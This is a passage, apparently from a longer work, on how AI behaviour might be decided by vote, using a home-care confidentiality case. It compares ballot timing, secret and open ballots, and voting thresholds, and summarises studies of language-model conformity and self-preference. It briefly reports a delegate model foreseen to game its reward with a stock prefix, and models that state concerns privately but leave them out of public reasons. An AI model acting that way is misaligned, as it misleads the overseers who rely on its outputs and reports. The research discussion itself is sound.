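ADEPT's personas argued over a fixed list, but discussion can also produce new options. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler propose an automated version of the moral parliament in which AI delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics rewrite each other's answers. Each delegate has three parts: a generator that writes an answer, a modifier that edits other delegates' answers, and an evaluator that scores answers from 0 to 1. The process has four steps:

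1. Each generator answers the question according to its own theory.
2. The answers pass round the circle until every other delegate has edited each one.
3. Every evaluator scores every edited answer.
4. The system multiplies each score by the credence in that delegate's theory, adds up the results, and chooses the answer with the highest total.

In training, a modifier earns rewards for edits that suit its own theory and for edits that suit the others. In the home-care case, a delegate for autonomy might change "tell the family now" to "tell the family unless the patient agrees to see the doctor this week". That could satisfy more people than A, B or C. Ouwerx and colleagues also foresee that a modifier could cheat by putting "it would be immoral to" in front of the original answer and then adding one that suits its own theory. Adding up scores also brings back the problem of comparing theories,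 which MacAskill used the Borda count to avoid.

The researchers have tested only the scoring. They showed Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 answers with human scores for each theory and asked them to score 20 more. The chatbots' errors, measured as squared differences from the human scores, were 35 to 72 percent smaller than when they gave each answer a single score for all three theories. That comparison is too easy, because no single score can match human scores of, for example, 1 for deontology and 0.1 for utilitarianism. The test also did not measure whether the delegates would find good compromises, which is the main reason to have a parliament.

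### Voting before, after, or both

A ballot before the discussion records what voters think independently, and a ballot afterwards records what they think once they have heard each other. Holding both costs little and shows who moved. Suppose the 100 voters in the 40-35-25 profile discuss the home-care case and then vote again:

| First choice before | A afterwards | B afterwards | C afterwards | Total before |
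|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tell the family | 25 | 15 | 0 | 40 |
| B: urge, then tell the doctor | 0 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| C: keep the secret | 0 | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Total afterwards | 25 | 40 | 35 | 100 |

Under plurality, A wins the first ballot and B wins the second. Support for C stays at 35, although five voters switched away from C and five others switched to it. The totals don't show these changes, so the organiser has to match each voter's two ballots to find them.

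The table still doesn't show why people moved. Asking them helps, and so does having them discuss in ten separate groups of ten. If each group ends up near the view of whoever spoke first, the order of speaking probably decided the outcome. If all ten groups move towards B, the arguments are a more likely cause, though a shared tendency, like the models' growing acceptance of harm, would produce the same result.

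One drawback of voting first is that it may commit voters to an answer. In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) gave 12 personas the murder case from the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other 11 to acquit. In 17 of 18 runs, the personas failed to reach a unanimous verdict. When starting votes were assigned as in the film, personas running on Llama-4-Scout changed their votes an average of 2.0 times per run. Without assigned votes, the average was 3.3, and one of the three runs ended in an acquittal. GPT-4o averaged about one change either way. Three runs per condition provide only weak evidence, and an assigned vote may commit a persona more or less than one it has chosen itself.

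With machine voters, the organiser can avoid the problem by collecting the second ballot from a fresh copy of the model that reads the discussion but not the first copy's initial answer. A fresh copy of GPT-4.1 might follow the last speaker, so it would be safer to show it the arguments without the verdicts.

The two ballots also need the same instructions. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen asked Gemini for verdicts on its own, it cleared the poster of blame about 27 percent of the time. When they told Gemini it was in a debate, that rose to about 51 percent in the first round, before it had seen the other model's answer. An organiser who compared Gemini's solo verdicts with its final ones would have attributed this effect of announcing a debate to the discussion itself.

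Which ballot should count depends on what the vote is for. If it is meant to settle a dispute fairly, the second should count, because people are entitled to change their minds. If the ballots are meant as evidence about the right answer, the first has the advantage that people voted independently, but they may have lacked important facts. The organiser could then give new voters the checked facts and arguments from the discussion and have them vote without talking to each other. The organiser should announce which ballot will count before voting starts, because anyone who chooses after seeing both sets of results in the table can decide whether the AI tells the family.

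## Secret and open ballots

Suppose a neighbour wants the AI to keep the patient's secret but knows that the patient's daughter will read her ballot. The neighbour may vote to tell the family, or not vote. With a secret ballot she can vote as she likes, but nobody can ask her to defend her choice. An organiser who promises a "transparent" vote could mean an open ballot, a secret ballot, or something else.

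### Four meanings of transparency

| What becomes visible | What it allows | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Who voted for what | Others can ask a voter for her reasons | Pressure, bribery and retaliation |
| The running tally | Later voters can learn from earlier ones | Copying |
| The ballots, once voting has closed | Anyone can repeat the count | Pressure on voters who expect publication |
| The method and totals only | Anyone can criticise the wording, electorate and rule | The organiser could miscount unnoticed |

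An organiser can decide separately whether to put names on ballots and whether to show a running tally. A tally without names can still sway voters, and a named ballot can still expose a voter even if nobody sees the count until the end. ADEPT's personas cast secret ballots after arguing openly, so each already had a good idea of the others' views.

In a small group, publishing the totals can reveal as much as publishing the ballots. If five people vote, a 5–0 result shows everybody how the others voted, and a 4–1 result shows this to the person who lost.

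### The arguments for secrecy and for openness

Ballots are traditionally kept secret to make threats and bribes useless. A company that sells the patient's medication might pay people to vote for telling the family. If they cannot prove how they voted, they can take the money and vote the other way. Secrecy gives this protection only if voters cannot waive it. If the neighbour can choose whether to show her ballot, the daughter can ask to see it and infer from a refusal how the neighbour voted.

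John Stuart Mill opposed the secret ballot. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that a vote is a trust that the voter holds for the public. If the vote belonged to the voter, he reasoned, no one could blame him for selling it. He therefore wanted people to vote "under the eye and criticism of the public". He accepted secrecy where powerful people could coerce voters, but thought that voters' own selfishness had become the greater danger in Britain. Parliament introduced the secret ballot in 1872.

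Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit revived Mill's argument for open voting in *Unveiling the Vote*, a 1990 article. They argue that one ballot among thousands rarely decides an election, so a secret voter loses almost nothing by voting carelessly or out of spite. If other people can see her ballot, she has a reason to vote in a way she can defend, because she wants them to think well of her. Annabelle Lever, a critic of Mill, replies that ordinary citizens are not officials and shouldn't have to justify themselves to their neighbours in order to vote.

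Mill's argument has very little force for the patient in a vote on AI behaviour. It has some for the neighbour, who is helping to decide what happens to somebody else's body. It has more for a nurse whom the organiser appointed to speak for patients, because they can't tell whether she did so unless they see her vote.

Brennan and Pettit's argument depends on the audience, since the neighbour can win the daughter's good opinion by voting to tell the family, even without a good reason. Much of what Brennan and Pettit want from openness doesn't require names. The organiser can publish every voter's reasons anonymously, and a bad argument is just as easy to criticise without a name on it. Names matter more when a voter has a conflict of interest, but the organiser can publish a list of voters and their interests without publishing their ballots.

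### What happens when people vote in public

*Threshold Disclosure in Collective Decisions* (Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht, 2026) reports an experiment in which students at the University of California, Berkeley, voted on whether transgender women should be allowed to compete in women's college sports. The researchers randomly assigned the students to vote privately, publicly, or under a mixed system described below. Public voting nearly doubled abstention and reduced support for the stigmatized option.

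Changes like these can reverse a result. Suppose 100 people choose between telling the family and keeping the secret. In private, 42 vote to tell, 48 vote to keep the secret and 10 abstain, so the AI keeps the secret. In public, 10 of those 48 abstain instead, and telling wins by 42 to 38.

The Berkeley experiment shows that open voting changes who takes part, so an organiser can't assume that it merely makes the same voters more careful. Someone who agrees with Mill could say that the public ballot improved the result because those ten had no defensible reason for their vote. That may be true of some of them, but people also stay silent when they have a good reason that their neighbours dislike, and the experiment doesn't show which reason applied to whom.

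Open voting can also harm decisions that have a correct answer. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (2018), Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes describe laboratory committees whose members had an incentive to appear competent. Transparency made the committees worse at pooling what their members knew, in both discussion and voting, although members revealed more than the researchers' theory predicted.

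### Why earlier votes may add nothing

*Keep Ballots Secret* (Rhim and Goyal, 2012) shows that, in a simple model, voters gain nothing from seeing the tally, even if they fear nobody and other people's votes are evidence.

Rhim and Goyal model a vote between two options, one of which is correct, and compare voters who see all the earlier votes with voters who see none. Each voter has a private piece of evidence, such as her own impression of a patient. They vote one after another, and an option wins if it gets a fixed number of votes, which need not be a majority.

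If 11 voters decide by majority and the first two vote to tell the family, the third has more reason to think that telling is right, which pushes her to vote the same way. But her vote changes the outcome only if the other ten split five to five. In that case, the remaining eight voters oppose telling by five to three, which offsets the two early votes. She therefore learns nothing from the early lead about the only case in which her vote matters, and she should rely on her own evidence.

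Earlier votes make the leading option more likely to be correct, but they also change how many more votes it needs. Rhim and Goyal prove that these two effects cancel exactly, so a voter who accounts for both behaves as if she had seen no earlier votes. They prove this by induction. Once the first person has voted, the others face the same problem with one fewer voter, a new estimate of the odds and a new number of votes to reach.

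This shows that open voting is useless, but not that it is harmful. The harm comes from voters who try to get their own vote right without considering how it affects the group's result. Suppose each of the 11 voters is right 60 percent of the time when she relies on her own evidence, but follows the crowd once one option leads by two votes. If the first two voters are both wrong, which happens 16 percent of the time, all the others copy them. Overall, the group is right about 69 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if nobody sees the tally.

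The result depends on several assumptions:

- Everybody agrees on how bad each kind of mistake would be.
- All the voters' evidence is equally good, and their errors are independent once the truth is fixed.
- Every ballot has equal weight and contains only a choice between the two options.
- The first voter behaves the same way whether or not others will see her vote. Rhim and Goyal checked this numerically for groups of up to nine but did not prove it in general.

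The assumption that voters have equal evidence is the easiest to break. Suppose a nurse is right 90 percent of the time and two neighbours are each right 60 percent of the time. If all three vote independently, their majority is right 79 percent of the time. If the neighbours see the nurse's vote and copy it, the majority is right 90 percent of the time. The organiser could get the same benefit by giving the nurse's vote more weight, but only if the organiser can identify the better judge beforehand.

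Rhim and Goyal also say their work concerns decisions under uncertainty, not votes that express preferences. Their theorem therefore does not apply if the home-care vote is meant to settle a dispute fairly. In that case, a voter may want to see the tally for tactical reasons. Under plurality, for example, supporters of B might switch to another option to keep A from winning.

### Names and tallies among language models

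Language models don't seem to reason like the voters in the theorem. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 work together on graduate-level science questions. Each model could write an answer or vote for an existing one, and any new answer restarted the vote. In the standard version, the models saw neither who had written an answer nor how the others had voted. The researchers then changed one of these conditions at a time.

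When the answers carried their authors' names, the share of GPT-5's votes that went to its own answer rose from 81.0 to 88.4 percent. GPT-5's answer won 40.9 percent of the time, up from 29.8 percent, and ties rose from 14.1 to 23.2 percent. The votes themselves stayed hidden, so this was not an open ballot. Naming the authors resembles telling the voters in the home-care case that the nurse proposed B. Anonymity removed only a small part of GPT-5's preference for its own work, since it gave itself about four in five of its votes even when the answers had no names on them.

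When models could see earlier votes, the answer that received the first vote won 67.8 percent of the time, compared with 54.1 percent when votes were hidden. For GPT-5's answers, the figure rose from 40 to 80 percent. Some models explained their votes by saying that an answer already had a majority. But they could also read the earlier voters' reasons, so persuasion may account for part of the rise. The figures don't show whether the winning answers were right, and none of the questions was about morality.

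Removing names from the tally might not prevent this. In conformity experiments, researchers usually tell a model that a colleague or a group gave a certain answer. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, repeated a wrong answer without attributing it to anyone. Six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, then abandoned 66.5 percent of their initially correct answers, compared with 10.3 percent when they were only asked again. Attributing the wrong answer to an expert panel increased the effect, but merely labelling it as a person's answer did not reliably do so. The study used factual and reasoning questions, but its results suggest that an organiser who wants independent machine ballots should hide the tally as well as the names.

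Voters can also split into factions when they see which company's model is speaking. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes games in which groups of 9 to 25 models had to reach agreement. The models formed factions along family lines in all 24 experiments where they could see labels for each other's families, and in none of the 12 without labels. False labels also produced factions, so the cause cannot simply be that related models think alike. Games with labels were slower, more expensive and less likely to end in success.

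### Telling a model that its ballot is secret

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, isolated the effect of secrecy. They told a model that it was in a meeting of 20 people who would choose a fruit to display in the room by majority vote. The model privately preferred, for example, the apple, and had asked a few others, who all wanted the banana. The two versions of the instructions differed only in whether the ballot was secret or every member would see the model's name and vote.

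Psychologists distinguish between conforming because others may know something useful and conforming to win their approval. The question of which fruit to display has no right answer, so Bito and colleagues treated the extra conformity under a named ballot as approval-seeking. When four people disagreed with them, four of the six models conformed more if named: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 and the larger Llama 3.1. The larger Llama conformed every time. The smaller Llama hardly conformed under any condition.

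The named ballot barely changed how GPT-5.1 voted. It conformed much more often when the instructions added that the vote would count in its performance review, and also more often when it would continue working with the same people. An organiser who tested only the named ballot would have concluded that it made little difference to GPT-5.1's vote who could see it.

This is easy to overinterpret. A polite person might also give way on a question about a banana but hold firm on one about a patient's confidentiality. The experiment's 120 repetitions per condition are also weaker evidence than 120 independent answers would be, because most of the models ran on a setting that makes them give nearly the same answer each time.

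The best evidence on ballots with serious moral stakes is less clear. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) includes an exploratory test in a simulated community that shares a resource. Four models voted on a proposal whose ballot carried a warning of severe harm. They stated any ethical concern in a private field and gave a reason that other agents could read. The researchers varied what the models were told about speaking out. Some received a personal threat, for example, while others were offered a reward for silence or promised protection. None of the six treatments clearly changed how many models approved the proposal.

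This is weak evidence against the idea that pressure always changes machine votes. The 672 ballots covered seven conditions, including a neutral one, with 96 ballots in each. The analysis then split these by whether the model reasoned before answering, and an effect large enough to decide a close vote could go unnoticed in samples of 48. The treatments also concerned what voters said publicly, and did not compare a secret ballot with a named one.

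Pressure could still have affected the models' statements. When resources were fatally scarce, models that reasoned first were 18.8 percentage points more likely to state a concern privately but leave moral language out of their public reason. The measure relied on keywords, so it may have missed concerns expressed in other words. But if models leave concerns out in this way in the home-care case, publishing only their public reasons would give readers an incomplete account of the vote.

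### Private judgements and public answers

In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) looked for groups in which most members privately disagree with a policy but support it in public because each thinks she is the only one who disagrees. The 100 scenarios concerned contested social norms, such as paternity leave and working hours. YS instructed 16 of the 20 agents in each group to oppose the policy privately. Across eight models, 64 to 94 percent of these dissenters did not oppose it in public.

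The instructions caused part of this conformity by telling dissenters that most people seemed to agree and that they themselves wanted to fit in. Without those two prompts, conformity still ranged from 52 to 92 percent. The scoring also counted neutral statements as conformity, even though these dissenters had only withheld their opinion. After a new speaker openly objected, opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48 percent of scenarios with GPT-4o, but in at most 26 percent with any other model. The dissenters were making statements in a discussion rather than casting ballots, but an organiser who judged opinion from the discussion would have got the majority wrong.

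Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Consensus*, came closer to an actual vote. They wrote 480 cases about suspicious payments, content moderation, fair hiring, medical privacy and workplace safety. Four copies of a model had to decide whether to proceed with an action, block it or send it for review. In one case, where the researchers consider review the correct answer, a bank client wants to move 5 million dollars through several new anonymous wallets and gives a vague explanation.

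Each copy first decided alone. It then saw the case with comments that hinted at a wrong answer without stating a vote, such as the remark that the client had "checked the boxes". In other versions, it saw neutral comments, a false statement that most of the others supported the wrong answer, or the hinting comments together with the other copies' real private decisions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the nine models:

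| Model | Alone | Neutral comments | Hinting comments | False majority | Others' private decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6 | 75.2 | 61.2 | 65.5 | 78.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80.1 | 81.1 | 57.9 | 63.4 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.0 | 72.8 | 29.2 | 26.1 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8 | 57.2 | 59.8 | 34.6 | 56.1 |

In 47.3 percent of cases, the number of correct Qwen2.5 7B copies fell from at least three out of four to at most one. Gemini lost more accuracy from hints than from the false majority, so hiding the votes would not protect it from the discussion. Llama did about as badly with neutral comments as with hints, which suggests that extra text of any kind hurt its performance.

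Sheshanarayana and colleagues found that revealing the private decisions corrected many of the mistakes. This gives openness only limited support. For the first three models, it only restored the accuracy they had before they saw anything. The organiser would have done as well by counting the private decisions. Because all four voters were copies of one model, showing a copy the others' decisions was much like reminding it of its own. The comments also contained arguments, so the experiment can't separate social pressure from persuasion. The cases involve fairness, privacy and safety, but their correct answers come from existing policies, which the home-care case lacks.

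A model that gives in may not have changed its view. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, studied this with factual questions that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, a model has to identify Spain to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. After the model had answered correctly, three scripted colleagues all gave the same wrong answer. Four open-weight models gave in 8 to 90 percent of the time.

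Ni and Zou then used a technique that translates a model's internal activity into the words it is likely to produce. In the models that gave in, they checked whether the original intermediate step was among the 100 most likely words. In the smaller of two Qwen models, it appeared there 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated name. The difference was 22 to 24 points in the larger Qwen and in Gemma, but only 3 in Llama.

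These models still represented a premise of the answer they had abandoned, though Ni and Zou point out that representing a premise is not the same as believing it. Artificially strengthening the premise sometimes brought back the original answer in the Qwen models, but not in Gemma or Llama. Counting these hidden answers instead of the stated ones would not help either. In the first round of free debates on factual questions, the most common stated answer was right slightly more often than the most common hidden one in all four models.

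When Ni and Zou hid a model's own earlier answer from it, the smaller Qwen gave in 89 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent when it could see that answer. The rate also rose for Gemma and the larger Qwen, but fell from 90 to 71 percent for Llama. A fresh copy used for a second ballot can't see its first one, so it may be much easier to sway, and it is more important to hide the other voters' verdicts from it.

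### Partial and delayed disclosure

The simplest compromise between a secret vote and one that people can check is to hide the ballots during voting and publish them later. This stops voters from copying each other, but it doesn't remove the pressure on those who know their ballots will be published. Since 1993, the committee that sets American interest rates, the FOMC, has published transcripts of its meetings after a delay of about five years. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found signs that members prepared more carefully after this change but also conformed more, and they judged that the better preparation mattered more. A five-year delay may do little to protect people who vote among neighbours, because they will probably still live near each other when the ballots are published.

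Publishing ballots without names lets anyone recount them. This works well for rankings of three options, because only six rankings are possible and many voters will submit the same one. It works badly for scores from 0 to 10, which allow 1,331 different ballots. Someone buying votes for C can tell one neighbour to give A 1 point, B 3 and C 10, tell another to give A 2, B 1 and C 10, and then look for those ballots in the published list. Publishing only the totals prevents this, but then an independent auditor has to check the ballots.

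**Committing in advance** stops voters from copying or changing their minds once they see other ballots. Each voter combines her ballot with a long random number and puts both through a one-way function *H*, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse:

code = *H*(ballot, random number)

While voting is open, the organiser publishes a code for each voter, computed from her ballot and a random number. After voting closes, each voter reveals her ballot and number, and anyone can check that they produce her code. Without the random number, anyone could compute the codes for the few possible ballots and see which one matched hers.

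Voters who have committed their ballots can still refuse to reveal them. In the 40-35-25 profile, C wins under instant runoff, which is the worst result for A's supporters. If 16 of them refuse, A has only 24 first choices and drops out, its ballots pass to B, and B wins by 49 to 35. The organiser can prevent this by collecting the random numbers with the ballots, but then voters have to trust her not to look early. The method also keeps a ballot secret only until the voter reveals it.

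Voters could also choose how many others must vote the same way before their own votes are revealed. In the third group of the Berkeley experiment (Braghieri and Bursztyn, 2025, *Threshold Voting Mechanism*), each student voted anonymously and then set such a threshold. This removed both the extra abstention and the loss of support for the stigmatised option, and it still revealed a third of the votes. Those votes are unlikely to be a fair sample, since people with popular opinions reach their thresholds more easily, so the anonymous totals are a better guide to what the group thinks.

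Cashman (2026), in *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts*, points out a weakness in this rule. The rule counts agreeing votes that stay private, but a voter who fears retaliation may need other people to be named alongside her. In his example, one person has already signed a public letter. Four others would sign if the total number of names, including their own, reached 2, 3, 5 and 5. The first two sign in turn, bringing the total to three. The last two each need five names, so neither will sign alone, since that would bring the total to only four. If someone collects both signatures privately and publishes them together, all five people are willing to appear.

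In the home-care vote, this would let a group of nurses defend secrecy publicly without any of them having to go first. It requires a trustworthy person to hold the names, and a leak would expose the people who wanted protection. The ballots should count whether or not the names are published. Otherwise, an unpopular opinion could lose votes simply because too few people shared it.

### Whether a machine needs privacy

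Another design keeps people's ballots secret but publishes the machines' ballots. A language model has no employer or neighbours to pressure it, and there is a strong reason to inspect its vote because one model may cast many ballots. If a count combines 40 machine ballots with 60 human ones, publishing the 40 doesn't reveal how any particular person voted. The organiser should still wait until people have voted, because publishing the machine ballots earlier would show them a partial count.

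A machine that votes as a person's proxy needs the same secrecy as a human voter, because its ballot reveals what that person thinks. If the patient's sister votes through a proxy, publishing its ballot exposes her to the family just as publishing her own would.

For models that vote on their own behalf, the case for privacy as a right depends on whether they have interests, which is part of Baum's unsettled question about standing. The practical case for privacy holds either way. Mentioning a performance review changed GPT-5.1's vote about fruit, though the model presumably had nothing to lose from one. If a model votes differently when it expects an audience, open voting can distort the result.

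The organiser can keep machine ballots secret more easily than human ones. She can run each model separately, show it no other votes and leave out any mention of who will read its answer. She can also keep a complete log for later inspection, but then she shouldn't tell the model that nobody will see its ballot. This secrecy may not last if the same models vote repeatedly. Published ballots could enter the text that developers use to train later models, which might then learn how earlier ones voted and how people reacted.

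Because models are cheap to question, the organiser can also test whether secrecy matters in her own case. She could give each machine voter the home-care ballot with Bito and colleagues' secret-ballot and named-ballot instructions, repeating each version several times with different wordings. If 40 percent of the answers favour telling the family under the secret ballot and 70 percent under the named one, publishing the machines' ballots won't make their votes trustworthy. She would first have to find out why the two instructions produced different answers.

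## Majority, supermajority and consensus

The organiser of the home-care vote has to decide how much agreement is enough. A majority is more than half the votes. A supermajority is a higher share, such as two thirds. Consensus means that everyone agrees, or nearly everyone if the organiser sets a lower threshold. An organiser who requires more than a majority must also say what the AI does if no option gets enough votes.

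### The default as a hidden option

There are four common answers:

- The status quo stands, so the AI goes on doing whatever it did before the vote.
- Discussion continues and the voters vote again.
- The AI defers to a person, such as the nurse on duty.
- Nobody records a preferred response for the scenario.

In all four cases, the default is itself an option that affects the patient, and nobody had to vote for it. While the voters keep talking, the patient keeps skipping tablets and the family doesn't know. If the AI defers to a nurse who always tells families, the result is the same as option A. If nobody records a response, the AI's other training will determine what it does when it meets such a patient.

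It can also win. In the 40-35-25 profile, suppose that another option can replace the default only if two thirds of the voters prefer it:

| Default | Strongest challenge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A: tell the family | 60 of 100 prefer B, and 60 prefer C | A stays |
| B: urge, then tell the doctor | 40 of 100 prefer A | B stays |
| C: keep the secret | 65 of 100 prefer B | C stays |

Whoever chooses the default here chooses the result, and also affects how willing people are to compromise. The 35 supporters of C can wait if the AI will keep the secret unless the voters agree on something else, but they have a strong reason to accept B if the AI will tell the family by default.

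The organiser must also say what the two thirds is a share of. If 60 people vote for a proposal, 25 vote against it and 15 abstain, it has 71 percent of the votes cast but only 60 percent of the electorate.

A high threshold makes most sense when one mistake is harder to undo than the other. An AI that keeps the secret today can still tell the family tomorrow, but once it has told them, it can't undo that. This is a reason to require more than a bare majority for telling, though a weaker one if the patient might die tonight.

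### What each threshold protects

Majority rule gives every vote equal weight, whichever side it is on. By contrast, under a two-thirds rule with secrecy as the default, every vote for secrecy cancels two votes for telling. Majority rule also always produces a winner between two options, unless the vote is tied. Its drawback is that 51 people can overrule 49 who care much more about the matter, and can do it again in the next scenario.

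Under consensus, nobody can be outvoted, so the larger group has to persuade the smaller one or offer it something. People should also find a decision easier to accept if they agreed to it. In the 40-35-25 profile, the obvious candidate is B, which has the fewest first choices but is the only option that everyone ranks first or second. A voter can rank B second and still find it unacceptable, so the organiser would have to ask whether everyone accepts B before calling it a consensus.

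The drawback of consensus is that it gives a veto to anyone who prefers the default. If the default is secrecy, one neighbour can stop the family from being told even if 99 other people want to tell them. A veto for the patient would be easier to defend, but then the organiser should give it to the patient openly rather than to everybody.

Unanimity also protects a minority only if the minority finds the default acceptable. Suppose the AI will tell the family unless everyone agrees that it shouldn't, and only the patient objects. The patient's veto doesn't help, because any other voter can block a change.

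### Why unanimity can produce worse verdicts

Criminal juries are the best-known example of a unanimity rule, which people usually defend as a protection for the innocent. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) built a model in which this rule can make both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty likely.

In a small example, six jurors initially think guilt and innocence are equally likely. Each then forms a private impression that is right 70 percent of the time, and each wants the verdict that is more likely to be correct. A conviction needs all six votes, and otherwise the defendant goes free.

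A juror whose own impression is that the defendant is innocent can change the verdict only if the other five all vote to convict. If those five are voting on their own impressions, there are five impressions of guilt and one of innocence. One of the five cancels hers, and the remaining four make the odds of guilt (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. She should therefore vote to convict, against her own impression.

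But the other jurors can reason in the same way, and then their votes tell her less. Suppose that jurors with an impression of innocence vote to convict with probability σ. Any given juror then votes to convict a guilty defendant with probability 0.7 + 0.3σ and an innocent one with probability 0.3 + 0.7σ. The reasoning reaches a stable point when a juror with an impression of innocence has no reason to prefer either vote:

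((0.7 + 0.3σ) / (0.3 + 0.7σ))⁵ = 0.7 / 0.3

This gives a σ of about 0.65, so jurors who privately lean towards innocence vote to convict about two thirds of the time.

| Rule and behaviour | Innocent defendant convicted | Guilty defendant acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, jurors follow their own impressions | 0.07% | 88.2% |
| Unanimity, jurors reason strategically | 18.6% | 48.5% |
| Four votes of six, jurors follow their own impressions | 7.0% | 25.6% |

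With four votes needed, jurors do best by voting according to their own impressions, and both kinds of mistake are less common than when jurors vote strategically under unanimity. Under unanimity, the chance of a wrongful conviction rises from 14.1 percent with three jurors to 18.6 percent with six, and it approaches 22.7 percent as the jury grows. Under a rule that requires any smaller fixed share of the votes, the chance of either error approaches zero as the jury grows. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls the persistence of wrongful convictions under unanimity the "Jury Paradox".

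People seem to reason somewhat like this. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) put groups of three or six people in a similar position and varied whether conviction required a majority or a unanimous vote, and whether members could talk first. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence. But the theory matched the groups' verdicts less well than it matched individual votes. The experiment is therefore better evidence that unanimity distorts votes than that it produces worse verdicts.

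Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, added two features of real trials to the analysis, mistrials and communication. If conviction and acquittal both require every vote and a split jury means a mistrial, a juror's vote can be decisive when all the others want to acquit, which gives her a reason to be honest about her doubts. And if six jurors with the same aim truthfully share their impressions, they all have the same evidence and should agree under any rule. Whether unanimity encourages them to share is less certain. Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, quotes Feddersen as saying that it doesn't seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

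The argument applies to the home-care case only if the voters are trying to answer a question of fact, such as whether the patient is in danger. A neighbour who doubts that the patient is in danger might still vote to tell the family because she assumes the others know something she doesn't. If she instead thinks that patients are entitled to their secrets, other people's votes give her much less reason to change hers, and she will use her veto.

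Unanimity can also be a reason for suspicion. *When Consensus Acquits* considers judges who may have been captured, so that somebody else controls their verdicts. Honest judges facing strong evidence and captured judges following orders are hardest to tell apart when the verdict is unanimous. The best rule may then be to convict if there is some dissent and acquit if there is none, as the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, did. A unanimous vote by forty copies of one language model to tell the family deserves similar suspicion, even if nobody controls their votes.

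### Majority and consensus among language models

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues compared seven ways for language models to settle on an answer in *Voting or Consensus?* (2025). Three personas running on the same model (the small Llama 3 8B in the main experiment) discussed each question. Under the three consensus protocols, they revised a shared answer until more than 50 percent, more than 66 percent or all of them agreed. Under the four voting protocols, they talked for three rounds and then either cast a single vote each, ranked the answers, approved as many as they liked, or divided up to 25 points among them. A tie led to another round, with a limit of five.

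The table gives average scores out of 100 on the six tasks. It leaves out approval voting, which ended without a decision 59 percent of the time because the models tended to approve everything.

| Task | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| Harder knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| Specialist questions (GPQA) | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 56.7 | 43.6 |
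| Multistep reasoning (StrategyQA) | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus suits knowledge tasks, where it led by 2.8 points on average, and voting suits reasoning tasks, where it led by 13.2 points. They suggest that the repeated checking involved in reaching consensus catches factual errors, while voting lets the models explore several lines of reasoning.

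The reasoning result is weaker than it looks. Two of the three tasks account for nearly all of it, and the largest gap, on the murder mysteries, arose partly because the small model failed to follow its instructions under consensus. With the larger Llama 3 70B, which followed them, the large gain from voting disappeared. On reading comprehension, consensus did better on questions that the text didn't answer, and stricter consensus did better still. This may be the most relevant result for ethics, where a group should sometimes conclude that it doesn't know enough.

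The experiment also can't show much about how high to set the threshold. With three voters, two votes make 66.7 percent, which meets both the majority and the supermajority requirement. The small differences between those two protocols are therefore probably noise.

*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, July 2026) reports a similar comparison on questions of Japanese law. For example, one question gives an article under which an adult under guardianship can make everyday purchases that nobody may later cancel, and asks whether the guardian may cancel a purchase of daily necessities. The correct answer is no. In one method, three personas debated until they all agreed, though a supermajority was enough at the time limit. In the other, they debated and then held a ranked vote. The figures are average percentages of correct answers over three years of questions. The 8, 30 or 32 in a model's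 name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | One model, plain question | Consensus | Ranked vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9 | 88.5 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2 | 88.6 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 71.9 | 64.5 | 68.5 |

Consensus did better than voting with the two larger models but worse with the two smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues think that larger models find each other's mistakes, whereas smaller ones agree too early with whatever they read first. This is plausible, but the study tested only four models, and both large ones come from the same family. There were 264 questions, so the 2.2-point lead for voting with Qwen3-8B amounts to about six questions. Llama3.1-8B would have done better with no discussion.

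Both studies judged answers by whether they were correct, so they do not settle which protocol suits a moral disagreement. Neither measured whether a minority was heard or whether the losers could accept the result, which are the main reasons for wanting consensus.

### The Habermas Machine

Instead of demanding agreement on a fixed list of options, an organiser can search for an option on which people are likely to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system at Google DeepMind that does this with written statements. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It works in five steps:

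1. About five people each write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the Schulze method, which Habermolt also uses, picks a winner from these predictions.
4. The people rank a few statements chosen in this way, and the system returns their collective favourite.
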